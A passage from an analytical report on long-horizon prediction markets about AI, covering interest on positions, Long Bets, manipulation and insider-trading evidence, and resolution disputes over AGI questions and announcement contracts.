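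Interest had a much clearer effect on participation. With a two-year wait, the ten traders together held about $17,000 in contracts without interest and about $62,000 with it. Interest did less to narrow the gap between bids and asks, which remained almost twice as wide as in the short markets.

The simulated bias is surprisingly small, since Maresca's extension of Antweiler's model had predicted about 6 points. Maresca concludes that earlier work may have exaggerated the problem, and compares the result with the 4.7 to 10.9 points that Page and Clemen supposedly found more than 100 days before expiry. Those numbers seem to come from other parts of Page and Clemen's results. The 4.7 points match the gap at 20 cents across all horizons, and 10.9% is how often political contracts at that price paid out.

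Maresca also argues that distant events look mispriced in exchange records partly because people know less about them, whereas every simulated trader received equally good information. Knowing less would explain poor Brier scores better than it would explain why contracts priced at 20 cents paid out only 15% of the time.

Another possibility is that the simulated traders underestimated the interest they were giving up. If the true probability is 5% and YES costs 7.8 cents, NO costs 92.2 cents and returns an average of 3% over two years. Savings would have returned 8% with no risk. Some traders may have bought NO hoping to resell it in a later round, but anyone who planned to hold it should not have bought it at that price. By contrast, at the annual rates that Gebele and Matthes estimate, real traders would want a discount of 6 to 12 cents on a near-certain dollar due in two years.

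The traders were also only told about the two-year wait in their instructions, and never had to leave money untouched while better opportunities came along. Maresca excluded cautious traders after early trials showed that they rarely took part, although real markets lose such people too. The 0.72 points is therefore best treated as a low estimate. The finding that interest brings in much more money is more convincing, because the effect is large and doesn't depend on small differences in price.

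### Interest, rewards and loans

Kalshi's near-certain contracts stay closer to a dollar than Polymarket's, and their prices depend less on the length of the wait. Gebele and Matthes consider this consistent with Kalshi's interest payments. They caution that the exchanges also differ in users, fees and how they settle questions, so interest may not be the cause.

Maresca reports that Kalshi paid 3.25% interest in February 2026. If that rate lasted five years while savings paid 4%, it would lower the highest YES price in the running example from 26 cents to about 13. But Kalshi can change the rate, so a trader who buys a five-year contract doesn't know how much interest it will earn.

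Polymarket's scheme is narrower. It pays 4% a year on the value of a position, which it samples at a random moment each hour. The company funds the payments from its own treasury and may change the rate or cap the total at any time. Its list of eligible questions, published before the November 2026 midterm elections, has 13 entries. All of them concern elections, political leaders or the war in Ukraine, so a contract on AI would have earned nothing. The most distant questions are about the 2028 presidential election.

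Open contracts on Polymarket's American exchange were worth about $360 million on 27 November, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket U.S. Market Open Interest Stands Near $360 Million* (2026). Extending the rewards to all of them at 4% would cost about $14 million a year.

Part of that money would buy no information, because someone who holds equal numbers of YES and NO contracts earns the reward without taking any risk on the outcome. Gebele and Matthes point out that this could even make matters worse for ineligible questions, since traders who can earn a safe 4% on an eligible question may demand a higher return before they trade an ineligible one.

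Polymarket has a separate scheme that rewards people for posting orders. According to the Polymarket Guide, a trader qualifies by posting a large enough order close to the midpoint, for example within five cents. Outsiders can now fund these rewards for a question of their choice. *Polymarket Traders Vote on Jesus' Return* (Capozzalo and Squiffs, 2026) reports that one user accidentally put $70,000 into the question of whether Jesus Christ would return before 2027, and that trading surged.

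A sponsor could use these rewards to attract traders to a neglected AI question. But unlike an LMSR subsidy, the rewards pay people for posting orders near the current midpoint, even if that midpoint is badly wrong. They also don't compensate someone who buys a contract and holds it for five years.

For a long time, Manifold lent players some of the play money they had tied up in open bets, so they could bet it on other questions. A play-money site can do this because it loses no real money if a player can't repay.

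### AI contracts open in late 2026

Most real-money AI contracts concern the near future. Kalshi's contract on the leading coding model resolves on 31 December 2026. Polymarket's question about Anthropic's valuation when it first sells shares to the public opened on 19 August 2026 and runs until 31 December 2027 at the latest. By early November, people had traded $319,365 across its eight outcomes, an amount that Kalshi as a whole handled every 18 seconds, on average, in the third quarter.

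Even within that question, most of the trading was on outcomes that could pay soon. "No IPO by December 31, 2027", which can only win at the end, had attracted $10,447, the least of the eight outcomes. That isn't clear evidence of discounting, because a YES contract on it cost 2.5 cents and traders had little to disagree about. But with so little trading, it is hard to judge how people would price a longer wait.

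The contract on whether OpenAI will announce before 2030 that it has attained AGI runs longer and is priced at 44 cents. If savings earn 4% and the contract earns no interest, nobody who puts the probability between 37% and 49% has a reason to trade at that price and wait about three years. Discounting distorts the price less here than in the running example, because the price is close to 50 cents, but opinion could still change considerably without moving the price.

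Manifold's question about the first general AI system has no fixed payout date. It can show how a crowd's forecast changes over the years, but not how much real money people would commit to such a bet, because players bet in the site's own currency.

### Fifteen years of Long Bets

The closest thing to a long record of long-term bets comes from Long Bets, a site that the nonprofit Long Now Foundation launched in 2002. Gwern (2017), in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, counted 29 bets in its first 15 years, or about two a year. Nine had finished. The other 20 had total stakes of $1,041,800, of which $1,000,000 was in the bet between Warren Buffett and Protégé Partners. By comparison, Intrade users traded about $230 million on the 2012 US presidential election.

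The rules explain much of this. Anyone can publish a prediction for $50, and an opponent can then bet against it. Each side puts up the same amount, at least $200, for at least two years, and the winner's chosen charity receives the money. The foundation invests the stakes cautiously and keeps half the growth.

Because the two sides must stake equal amounts, a bet shows only that one person thinks the event is more likely than not and the other disagrees. In the running example, everyone believes the probability is 10%, so they would all want NO and nobody could bet. Two people who put the probability at 5% and 45% couldn't bet with each other either, despite disagreeing strongly.

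Low returns make long bets even less attractive. Gwern assumes that the stakes grow by 3% a year and that the same money would earn 7% in the stock market. A donor who bets for *t* years then needs a probability *p* of winning high enough that 2*p* × 1.03^*t* exceeds 1.07^*t*. Otherwise their charity would do better if they invested the money and donated it later.

| Length of the bet | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years | 18 years |
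|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of winning needed | 54% | 60% | 73% | 89% | 99% |

Even a certain win isn't worth betting on if the wait is longer than about 18 years. If the stakes earned nothing, the limit would be between 10 and 11 years.

Gwern also tried to use the site and found about 41 open predictions that looked wrong enough to bet against. Among expired predictions, false ones outnumbered true ones by more than three to one. In April and May 2017, Gwern offered to bet against four open predictions, including claims that teleportation and self-replicating factories would arrive by 2020. Only one of the four predictors had shown interest by the time of writing. Publishing a prediction doesn't commit the predictor to accept a bet, so people could make bold claims while risking only the fee.

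It is hard to say how much the long wait contributed to the failure, because the site was also nearly unusable for several years and received little publicity. But some people accepted a long wait when the subject mattered to them. The outstanding bets in 2017 included $20,000 on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Buffett and Protégé, who had by far the most at stake, kept their money out of the foundation's fund. Each bought bonds for $318,250 that would be worth $500,000 after ten years, so the growth in the bonds' value paid for more than a third of the prize.

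## Manipulation and inside information: theory, experiments and field cases

When few people trade, as on most distant questions, one person with an ulterior motive can have a large effect. That person might do any of three things:

- They might trade to move the price because they want readers to believe it.
- They might place a bet and then change the outcome, for example by delaying a product launch.
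- They might trade on secret knowledge, which moves the price closer to the truth at the expense of whoever takes the other side.

Someone could also try to sway the people who settle the question, but that depends on the resolution rules more than on the trading.

### Why a manipulator might improve the forecast

In *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, Hanson and Oprea (2009) argue that adding a manipulator can make prices more accurate on average. In their model, other traders suspect a manipulator is present but don't know what price the manipulator wants. These traders can therefore allow for the average manipulator, but not for a particular one.

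Suppose half the strangers who buy a lot of YES in the running example have seen test results that raise the probability to 30%, and the other half know nothing and want to create a headline. The other traders can't tell them apart, so they should raise their estimate to 20% after such a purchase. That is ten points too high if the buyer is a manipulator and ten points too low if the buyer is informed, but right on average. Anyone who finds out which kind of buyer it was can expect to gain ten cents per contract, by selling YES if it was a manipulator and buying YES if it was an informed trader. The manipulators' losses therefore give other people a financial reason to investigate.

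In *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson concedes that this is not an absolute guarantee. One reader asked how someone with real inside knowledge could prove they weren't a manipulator. In the example they can't, so their news moves the price only halfway to where it should be.

The argument depends on traders who are willing to bet against a wrong price, and a five-year AI contract may not have them. Suppose a manipulator pushes the price from 10% to 50% in an LMSR with *b* = $1,000. If the question resolved tomorrow, a trader who believed 10% would push the price back to 10% and expect to gain $368. If it resolved in five years and the market paid no interest, the same trader would stop at 26%, with an expected gain worth only about $120 today.

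A more careful manipulator would push the price only to 26%. This costs $196, and nobody who believes the probability is 10% and plans to hold until resolution has any reason to trade against it. Pushing the price down is harder because YES becomes worth buying for such a trader below 8.2 cents. A long wait therefore mostly protects people who want to exaggerate the probability of unlikely events. Interest on positions would reduce that protection.

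### Laboratory tests

In 2006 Hanson, Oprea and David Porter reported an experiment in which some traders had a reason to distort the price. The others compensated by changing the offers they would accept, and prices stayed about as accurate as before. *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, by Oprea, Porter and colleagues, added outsiders who knew only the prices and had to forecast what the assets were worth. The prices reflected only part of what the traders knew, but they significantly improved the outsiders' forecasts. When the researchers gave some traders a stake in those forecasts, those traders tried to manipulate the price. Hanson thinks the laboratory results confirm the theory.

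Porter later helped produce evidence against it. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, found that well-funded traders whose only goal was manipulation could stop prices from combining traders' information and mislead people who relied on those prices. The manipulators mainly distorted completed trades, so unfilled orders might be a better guide than the last price when someone is manipulating a market.

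Manipulators can also do harm by making people distrust a good forecast. In an experiment reported in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan found that managers choosing a policy made too little use of the information in prices when manipulators were present. Suspicion of manipulation also led to worse choices, even when there was none.

### Large bets at racetracks and on elections

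In *Can Asset Markets be Manipulated?*, Camerer (1996) placed $500 bets at a large racetrack and $1,000 bets at a smaller one, then cancelled them before the race. The bets visibly moved the odds compared with those on similar horses, but the net effect on other people's betting was close to zero.

This is reassuring about racetracks, where bettors have seen many similar races and learn the result within minutes, but less so about pools that stay open for years. Camerer could cancel his bets for free, and under the same rule anyone in a five-year pool could keep the displayed odds wherever they liked until the last day. In a pool with $900 on NO and $100 on YES, a temporary $400 bet on YES would raise the implied probability from 10% to 36%.

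For *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, Rhode and Strumpf (2006) ran an experiment on the Iowa Electronic Markets during the 2000 presidential campaign. One of them made 11 trades about ten days apart, using the last digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose which party to back. The trades totaled $3,116, about 2% of all the money traded in those markets. They took place in the evening, when few people were watching and nobody could easily check for news.

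Rhode and Strumpf's trades moved prices by about 4% in the first half hour. Other traders undid half of this change within two hours and all of it within twelve. The Iowa Electronic Markets ran two linked markets on the election, one on who would win the most votes and one on vote shares. When Rhode and Strumpf traded in only one of them, prices in the other hardly moved, which suggests that people did not mistake the trades for news.

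Rhode and Strumpf also studied an apparent attack on TradeSports, an online exchange, on 15 October 2004. A single trader drove the price of George W. Bush's re-election from 54 to 10 in three minutes. The effect on prices was no longer statistically detectable three minutes after the selling stopped, and the trader would have lost more than 10% by buying the contracts back immediately. But if the aim was publicity, the attack succeeded, because it received wide press coverage and required only about $20,000. A full-page advertisement in *The Wall Street Journal*, which covered the story, would have cost $200,000.

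Election betting in New York provides a longer record, from 1880 to 1944, and party officials openly placed large bets. Rhode and Strumpf found 19 occasions when newspapers reported charges of deliberate manipulation. In presidential races, the Democrats' price rose by about 12 cents around the time of a charge against their side, then fell back on the second day. When they added races for governor and mayor, the price was still somewhat high after five days. Manipulation may affect prices for longer in smaller markets, but newspaper charges don't prove manipulation, and nobody knows what the price would otherwise have been.

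### Random trades on Manifold

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, solved that problem by choosing markets at random. Between December 2023 and April 2024 they took 817 yes/no questions on Manifold and bought YES in some until the price rose by five points, bought NO in others until it fell by five, and left the rest alone. The questions had 27 traders each on average, and many were about AI. The two sets of bets opened a gap of ten points between the average prices, which closed slowly:

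| Time since the bets | Gap between the two groups |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 1 week | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

Rasooly and Rozzi avoided any market that would have cost more than 200 units of play money ($2 at the exchange rate for charitable donations) to move. So a bet worth $2 or less could visibly affect a forecast two months later.

Thin trading probably explains the difference from the Iowa result. Manifold's automated trader never moves a price back by itself, so a distorted price stays until somebody trades to correct it. After a week, prices had recovered by 33% in markets with more traders than the median and by 17% in the others. They had recovered by 47% where Metaculus had the same question and by 23% where it did not, though chance could plausibly explain that difference.

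Simulations by Rasooly and Rozzi show why a manipulated price may never fully recover. In one, 11 traders had $100 each and beliefs spread evenly from 0 to 100%. After the price was pushed five points, it settled with only about 40% of the change reversed, because cautious traders won't stake everything on a small advantage. Traders reversed less of the change when they also treated the price as evidence, and none of it when they simply believed the new price.

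Play money can't fully explain why the price changes lasted. When Manifold briefly offered contracts in a currency exchangeable for dollars, Rasooly and Rozzi pushed 110 prices up or down by four points, spending an average of $15.72 per market. The resulting gap narrowed substantially over six days but didn't close. Prices seemed to recover faster than in the main experiment, perhaps because these markets were more active.

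Both experiments probably understate the danger to long-horizon questions. The main experiment left out questions that resolved after 2025, partly because Rasooly and Rozzi thought questions with very long horizons might be easier to manipulate. They also made only one bet per market, whereas a determined manipulator could bet repeatedly. On the other hand, five points is a small push, and a jump from 10% to 50% might make people suspicious enough to correct it.

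### Traders with millions to spend

David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi examined a much more expensive case. In the last two weeks of the 2012 presidential campaign, one trader on Intrade lost nearly $4 million betting on Mitt Romney. The trader may have wanted Romney to look competitive, but may also have been hedging or simply wrong.

In 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* reported a $30 million wave of bets on Donald Trump that moved prices on Polymarket, and many people suspected manipulation. The bets paid off when Trump won. At the time, an outside observer could not reliably distinguish a manipulator from a confident, wealthy trader.

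*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulated large traders with biased beliefs. Each trader shifted the price in proportion to their share of the money in the market, and the distortion lasted longer when others learned slowly or copied the crowd. A budget of $100,000 would barely move the price in a presidential election market, but it could dominate an obscure AI contract for years.

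### Changing the outcome

A trader who controls the outcome can profit without misleading anyone. The contract on whether OpenAI will announce AGI before 2030 is an obvious target, because the company decides whether to make the announcement. At 44 cents, each YES contract would earn 56 cents for someone who could make the announcement happen.

The company has little reason to do this, because a false claim of AGI could cost it far more than it could win in a small market. An employee who controls a detail that hardly matters to the company is a greater danger. Suppose an engineer holds 10,000 NO contracts, bought at 30 cents, on whether a model will be released by 31 December. The engineer would make $7,000 by finding a reason to postpone the release from that day to the next. A contract that depends on a leaderboard's standings at an exact hour creates a similar opportunity, since developers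 choose when to submit their models.

The forecast can look very accurate in such cases. If the engineer buys NO and then causes the delay, the price moves in the right direction before the event, but a reader who wanted to know how fast AI was advancing draws a false conclusion from it.

An LMSR limits how much someone with inside information can earn. With the liquidity parameter *b* set to $1,000 and a price of 10%, a trader certain of YES can gain at most $2,303. An order book has no fixed limit, because profit depends on how much other people are willing to bet. A sponsor can also reduce the danger by resolving the question with an independent test instead of a company's announcement, and by asking whether the event will happen in a given quarter instead of on a given day.

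### Insider trading on AI and other secrets

Employees of AI companies can know release dates and test results weeks before anyone else. In February 2026, Knibbs's *OpenAI fired an employee for insider trading on prediction markets like Polymarket* reported the first publicly known dismissal for such trading at a major AI developer. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades. Its rules forbid staff to use confidential information for personal gain, "including in prediction markets", as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*.

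There may have been other cases of insider trading. Unusual Whales, a firm that tracks trading, flagged 77 suspected insider trades around OpenAI events. According to Ground News, 13 new accounts on Polymarket bet $309,486 in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the bettors worked for OpenAI. Some may have acted on rumours, and anyone who searches hundreds of past events for well-timed bets will find some that were just lucky.

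Cases outside AI development show how much money can be at stake and how authorities have responded:

- In May 2026 federal prosecutors charged a Google engineer over bets on the year's most popular searches. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, alleges that the engineer risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket in late 2025 and made about $1.2 million. The engineer allegedly placed new bets as Google's internal data changed, switching from one musician to another when the second took the lead, according to Fortune (2026).
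- About a month earlier, prosecutors had charged an American special forces sergeant with using classified information about a military operation, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Engineer Charged With Insider Trading on Polymarket* (2026). The alleged profit was $400,000, LatestLY's *US Justice Department Charges Google Engineer with USD 1.2 Million Insider Trading* reports.
- Kalshi investigated a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast, who had traded about $4,000 with "near-perfect" success. As Pollard (2026) reports in *MrBeast fired video editor after the predictions market Kalshi accused the employee*, the editor lost the job in March.

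The charges against the Google engineer include a violation of the Commodity Exchange Act, which carries up to ten years in prison. If the courts agree with the prosecutors, an AI developer's employee who bet on a secret release date could face the same charge. Companies have also begun to tighten their own rules. Apple wrote restrictions on employees' use of prediction markets into a filing in November 2026, according to AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026).

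### Should insiders be allowed to trade?

The argument for letting insiders trade is that they know the most. If a laboratory's unpublished tests raise the chance of meeting a threshold from 10% to 30%, a ban keeps the public price at 10% until somebody else finds out. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that exchanges courted insiders, arguing that their bets provide a signal. For governments, early warning of a dangerous capability could be worth much more than the money other traders would lose.

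But much inside information has no such value. In the Google case, readers could have gained at most a few weeks' notice of which celebrity people had been searching for, and other traders allegedly paid about $1.2 million for it. Trading can also reveal information that should stay secret. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) describes bets that made military plans public. A competitor or a hostile government could similarly infer from a sudden jump in an AI contract's price that a training run had succeeded.

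Insiders also drive other traders away, because sellers must raise their prices to cover losses to informed buyers, as in the earlier example of unpublished test results. If insiders are allowed to trade, prices in an order book may therefore reflect good information in the last weeks before an announcement, but the book may be nearly empty for the years before it. This is a bad tradeoff for a five-year question, because hardly anyone in 2026 has inside knowledge of what a system will do in 2031.

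Permission to trade can also change how insiders behave at work. An employee with a bet has a reason to delay a result, or to keep it from colleagues until the employee has finished buying. Banning insiders from trading has a drawback on AI questions, because a large share of the people who understand the technology work for a few companies. A broad ban would exclude their general expertise along with their inside information.

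Enforcement against insiders is uncertain. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argues that transparent trading helps to expose them (Stephanie, 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*). The MrBeast case supports this, but it involved a run of suspiciously good bets, and someone who places a single bet on one release date is much harder to notice.

The mechanism affects who loses money to insiders. On an LMSR, an insider's profit comes largely from a sponsor who has chosen to pay for information and has capped the loss in advance. Polls such as LEAP can include industry experts without letting them win money from anyone. Those experts still owe their employers confidentiality, but they can share their general judgement and have less to gain from using secrets.

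### What it costs to mislead readers

Suppose somebody wants to move the forecast in the running example from 10% to 30%. The order book has the four orders described earlier, the pool holds $1,000, and the poll has 17 honest forecasters who all say 10%. The last column ignores interest.

| Mechanism | What the manipulator does | Money needed | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSR, *b* = $1,000 | Buys 1,350 YES contracts | $251 | $116 |
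| Thin order book | Buys 40 YES contracts at 18¢ and bids 25¢ for one more | $7.45 | $3.20 |
| Parimutuel pool | Bets $286 on YES just before closing | $286 | $190 |
| Poll, simple mean | Opens five accounts that say 100% | None | None |
| Poll, median | Opens 18 accounts that say 30% | None | None |

These costs depend on the invented sizes. With *b* at $10,000, the LMSR would cost ten times as much to move. But the order book's weakness also appears in real markets. On Polymarket's question about Anthropic's valuation, the highest bid for "$2.00–2.25 trillion" was 3.2 cents, the lowest ask was 11.1 cents and the site displayed 7%. A new bid at 10 cents would have raised the midpoint to nearly 11%, although people had already traded $52,326 on that outcome.

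The 25-cent bid in the invented order book would also be fairly safe, and the manipulator could leave it there for months. Accepting it means buying NO at 75 cents, and a trader who puts the probability of YES at 10% and must wait five years without interest would pay at most 74.0 cents.

A pool is most vulnerable to manipulation just before it closes, when nobody has time to respond. *Gramm-McKinney Study Shows Late CAW Activity in NY Pools is Growing* describes sharp swings in the odds at New York racetracks after large computer-assisted bets in the final seconds. Those bettors want profit, but someone who wanted to mislead readers could use the same timing. In a pool that stops taking bets in January 2027, the distorted odds would then stand as the forecast for five years.

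A poll that anyone can join is the cheapest to attack, because submitting a forecast is free. Rules about who can take part and how their forecasts are combined protect it. The median resists extreme answers, but a recency filter can undo that resistance. If the organiser keeps only the newest 20% of forecasts and this leaves four, three new accounts can bring the median to 30% because they supply three of those four.

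Weighting people by track record gives new accounts almost no influence, but it makes a few forecasters worth corrupting. If one forecaster has 13 times the weight of each of the other 16, that person can move the weighted mean to 30% alone by stating 55%. At $1,000 per Brier point, the lie would cost them an expected $202.50, payable in 2031. A company with billions at stake could easily cover that. A closed panel of known experts, combined by a median, is harder to capture because the manipulator would have to win over nine of the 17.

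Markets can also cap how far the price moves at one time, as Huang and Shoham propose in *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*. They analyse a market scoring rule with a manipulator who doesn't care about losing money. This person imitates traders who have received very good news, so the others can't ignore every large purchase. A cap would slow down honest traders with important news too, and somebody with several accounts could get around a cap applied to each person separately.

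A sponsor could also run a poll beside the market and publish both figures. Rasooly and Rozzi's result for questions that also appeared on Metaculus suggests that traders correct a distorted price faster when they can compare it with another estimate. The two forecasts would need different participants, or at least separate accounts and identity checks, so that someone who gained control of one would not automatically control the other.

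## Resolution disputes and platform failures: case evidence

Someone who can't move the price may still profit by influencing the ruling. But most disputes arise without manipulation, because events often turn out in ways the question's author never imagined. Resolution risk, the chance that the payout doesn't match the event people meant to forecast, distorts forecasts of unlikely events the most.

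Suppose traders put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2%, and there is a 5% chance that the ruling will be wrong whether or not it happens. A YES contract pays $1 if the catastrophe happens and the ruling is correct (1.9%), or if it doesn't happen and the ruling is wrong (4.9%). Ignoring interest, the contract's fair price is 6.8 cents, more than three times the believed probability, and 72% of YES payouts would be mistakes. In general, the fair price is *p* + *e*(1 − 2*p*), where *p* is the believed probability and *e* is the error rate.

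The effect depends on the kind of mistake. This table shows fair YES prices with a 5% error rate:

| Believed probability | Errors in both directions | Only false YES rulings | Only false NO rulings | Rulings that pay both sides 50¢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.8¢ | 6.9¢ | 1.9¢ | 4.4¢ |
| 10% | 14.0¢ | 14.5¢ | 9.5¢ | 12.0¢ |
| 50% | 50.0¢ | 52.5¢ | 47.5¢ | 50.0¢ |

Readers can't easily correct for this. If a contract costs 6.8 cents, the implied belief is 3.0% with an error rate of 4%, 2.0% with an error rate of 5%, and 0.9% with an error rate of 6%. Nobody can estimate the error rate of a future ruling that precisely.

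Scored polls have the same problem, because the ruling determines the score. A forecaster who believes the probability is 2% gets the best expected score by reporting 6.8%. On a question that won't resolve for decades, people may instead ignore the resolution criteria and forecast their own idea of AGI, so the combined answer can mix forecasts of different events.

### Metaculus' two questions about AGI

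Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, opened the easier of Metaculus' two main AGI questions. The original wording survives in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020). It requires a single system that can do four things:

- Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize.
- Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a machine can tell what a pronoun refers to.
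- Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The Loebner contest last ran in 2019 and never awarded its silver prize, so Metaculus had to decide what would have won it. Its moderators settled on an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. The limit on SAT exams in training data was also hard to enforce, because AI companies rarely disclose what they train on, and Metaculus later dropped the limit.

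In October 2025 about 1,700 forecasters on Anthony's question gave a median date of 17 October 2027. By February 2026 some people thought the question was nearly settled, although it requires one system to meet all four conditions. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three conditions as met, each by a different system: the Turing test by GPT-4.5, the Winograd test by GPT-3 and the SAT by GPT-4. GPT-3 scored only about 78% on Winogrande, the question's example of a Winograd test. In GPT-4.5's best-known Turing test, judges took it for the human 73% of the time, but each conversation lasted five minutes.

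Newer models may be able to meet all four conditions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. But the question resolves only if somebody demonstrates the abilities or a developer confidently states that its system has them, and AI companies have little reason to test their best models on a game from 1984.

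Under the original rules, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice settle disputes by majority vote. The question can stay open until 2200, long after the author could serve on the panel.

Metaculus' harder question is about the first general AI system. A February 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* requires the system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio, and to average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions. The system must also be able to control a robot that assembles a detailed model car, such as a 1:8 scale Ferrari. Metaculus' administrators decide whether a Turing test was well designed.

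These conditions could make the date misleading in either direction. The question would stay open if a system could do all office work but couldn't assemble the car. A system that met every condition might still fail at projects that take weeks, because all the tests are short. Judges could also identify many commercial models as AI, however capable, by asking for instructions that their developers forbid them to give. In early December 2026 the question was still open, and the median forecast from about 1,900 Metaculus forecasters was 15 April 2030.

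### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor have a $20,000 bet on Long Bets about whether a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. Kurzweil says one will. They wrote detailed rules in 2002. Three judges each hold a two-hour typed interview with each of four contestants, one computer and three humans. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the contestants by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must at least equal that of two of the three humans.

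The rules prevent anyone from settling the bet with a five-minute chat, but they also require somebody to organise the test, recruit the judges and enter a machine. If nobody runs the test by the end of 2029, Kapor wins even if several existing systems could have passed. This risk can only favour Kapor, as in the "only false NO rulings" column of the table, so someone who is 80% sure that a capable system will exist should give Kurzweil less than an 80% chance of winning.

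A three-member committee oversees the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or appoint someone to fill it, and these two members choose the third. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation chooses. The rules give both sides a say and provide a way to replace people who can't serve, unlike the original procedure for Metaculus' weakly general question.

### Contracts on an AGI announcement

A contract on an announcement doesn't require testing a machine, but someone still has to decide what counts as an announcement. Polymarket's version, reproduced in Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*, pays if OpenAI "or an official representative of the company" announces by the end of 2026 that it has created AGI. Kalshi's version on Solflare requires the outcome to be "verified from OpenAI". In April 2026, its price implied a 15% chance of an announcement before 2027.

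Polymarket's contract for 2025 was easy to settle. NO shares traded at 99.9 cents in the last trades listed in Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025*.

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 tested the wording. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era," but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

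A YES holder could argue that the president of OpenAI is an official representative and made the remark at an official briefing. A NO holder could answer that a personal belief is not a company announcement. Three days later, Jensen Huang, CEO of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that Astra had achieved AGI (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). Huang doesn't speak for OpenAI, but Polymarket's rules also allow resolution based on a consensus of credible reporting. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* had noted in June that the contract relies on several sources but doesn't specify which one prevails if they conflict.

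Most of a contract's price can come from the chance of an ambiguous statement. Suppose a contract pays $1 if it resolves to yes, and a trader sees a 5% chance of a clear announcement and a 20% chance of an ambiguous one, which has an even chance of resolving it to yes. The contract is worth 15 cents, and 10 cents of that depend on how someone will interpret the statement.

Authors can clarify the rules later, but by then people have already placed bets. On Manifold's *AI Singularity Props*, a user asked what would count as xAI announcing AGI. The answer was that an authorised representative would have to claim it explicitly through an official channel, and that third-party claims would not count. Under that wording, Huang's post would not count, and Brockman's remarks probably wouldn't either.

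Another Manifold market asked whether OpenAI would claim or even "hint at" having AGI by the end of 2025. It attracted about 1,800 traders and roughly a million units of play money, according to Manifold's *Will OpenAI hint at [read description] or claim to have AGI*. Its creator then deleted their account. In the comments on Manifold's *Will OpenAI hint at or claim to have AGI by 2025 end?*, one trader was confident the creator had cared about actual AGI, but didn't know how literally a replacement judge would read the rules. The trader worried that OpenAI's executives might claim AGI just to get out of a contract.

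### Fixed measurements and named judges

When a question resolves on a published score, the test conditions matter as much as the threshold. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, which let the model keep its own notes. It scored 99.9% with software that also preserved its internal reasoning between requests. A contract on whether any model would reach 90% could therefore resolve either way unless its author had specified the software. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at $19,000 instead of $26,000, so a spending limit would not have settled which score counted.

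A ruling can be correct about a score and still be a poor answer to the question people cared about. Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* quotes the ARC Prize Foundation as saying it does not claim that Astra is AGI. In the same article, a critic named Walsh says the benchmark measures only a specific part of AGI and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI.

A named judge can handle cases that the question's writer didn't foresee. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, which requires no benchmark. But suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance, and thinks Bostrom would affirm it 60% of the time if it existed and 2% of the time if it didn't. The right forecast is then 4.9%, and an affirmation would have a 39% chance of being mistaken. Bostrom could also die, retire from public life or decline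 to comment, any of which would make NO more likely.

Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* depended on how the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky interpreted their own bet, which left room for them to disagree about its terms. Before the 2025 contest, traders discussed whether a new model could qualify by solving an earlier year's problems that it had not seen. AI systems reached gold-medal level on the 2025 contest that July, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which made the question about old problems much less important.

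### How token holders settle a dispute

Polymarket's main exchange uses a system called UMA, in which people who own a digital token can vote on disputed outcomes. The process has five steps:

1. Someone proposes an outcome and deposits a bond, typically $750.
2. Other people have two hours to challenge the proposal by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the outcome becomes final.
3. A first challenge usually starts a new round with a new proposal. A second challenge sends the question to UMA's token holders.
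4. The token holders discuss the evidence and then vote. They keep their votes secret until voting closes, and a person's influence depends on how many tokens they have committed.
5. The market pays according to the vote, which can also divide the money equally between YES and NO. Whoever was right about the proposal recovers their bond and receives part of the other side's.

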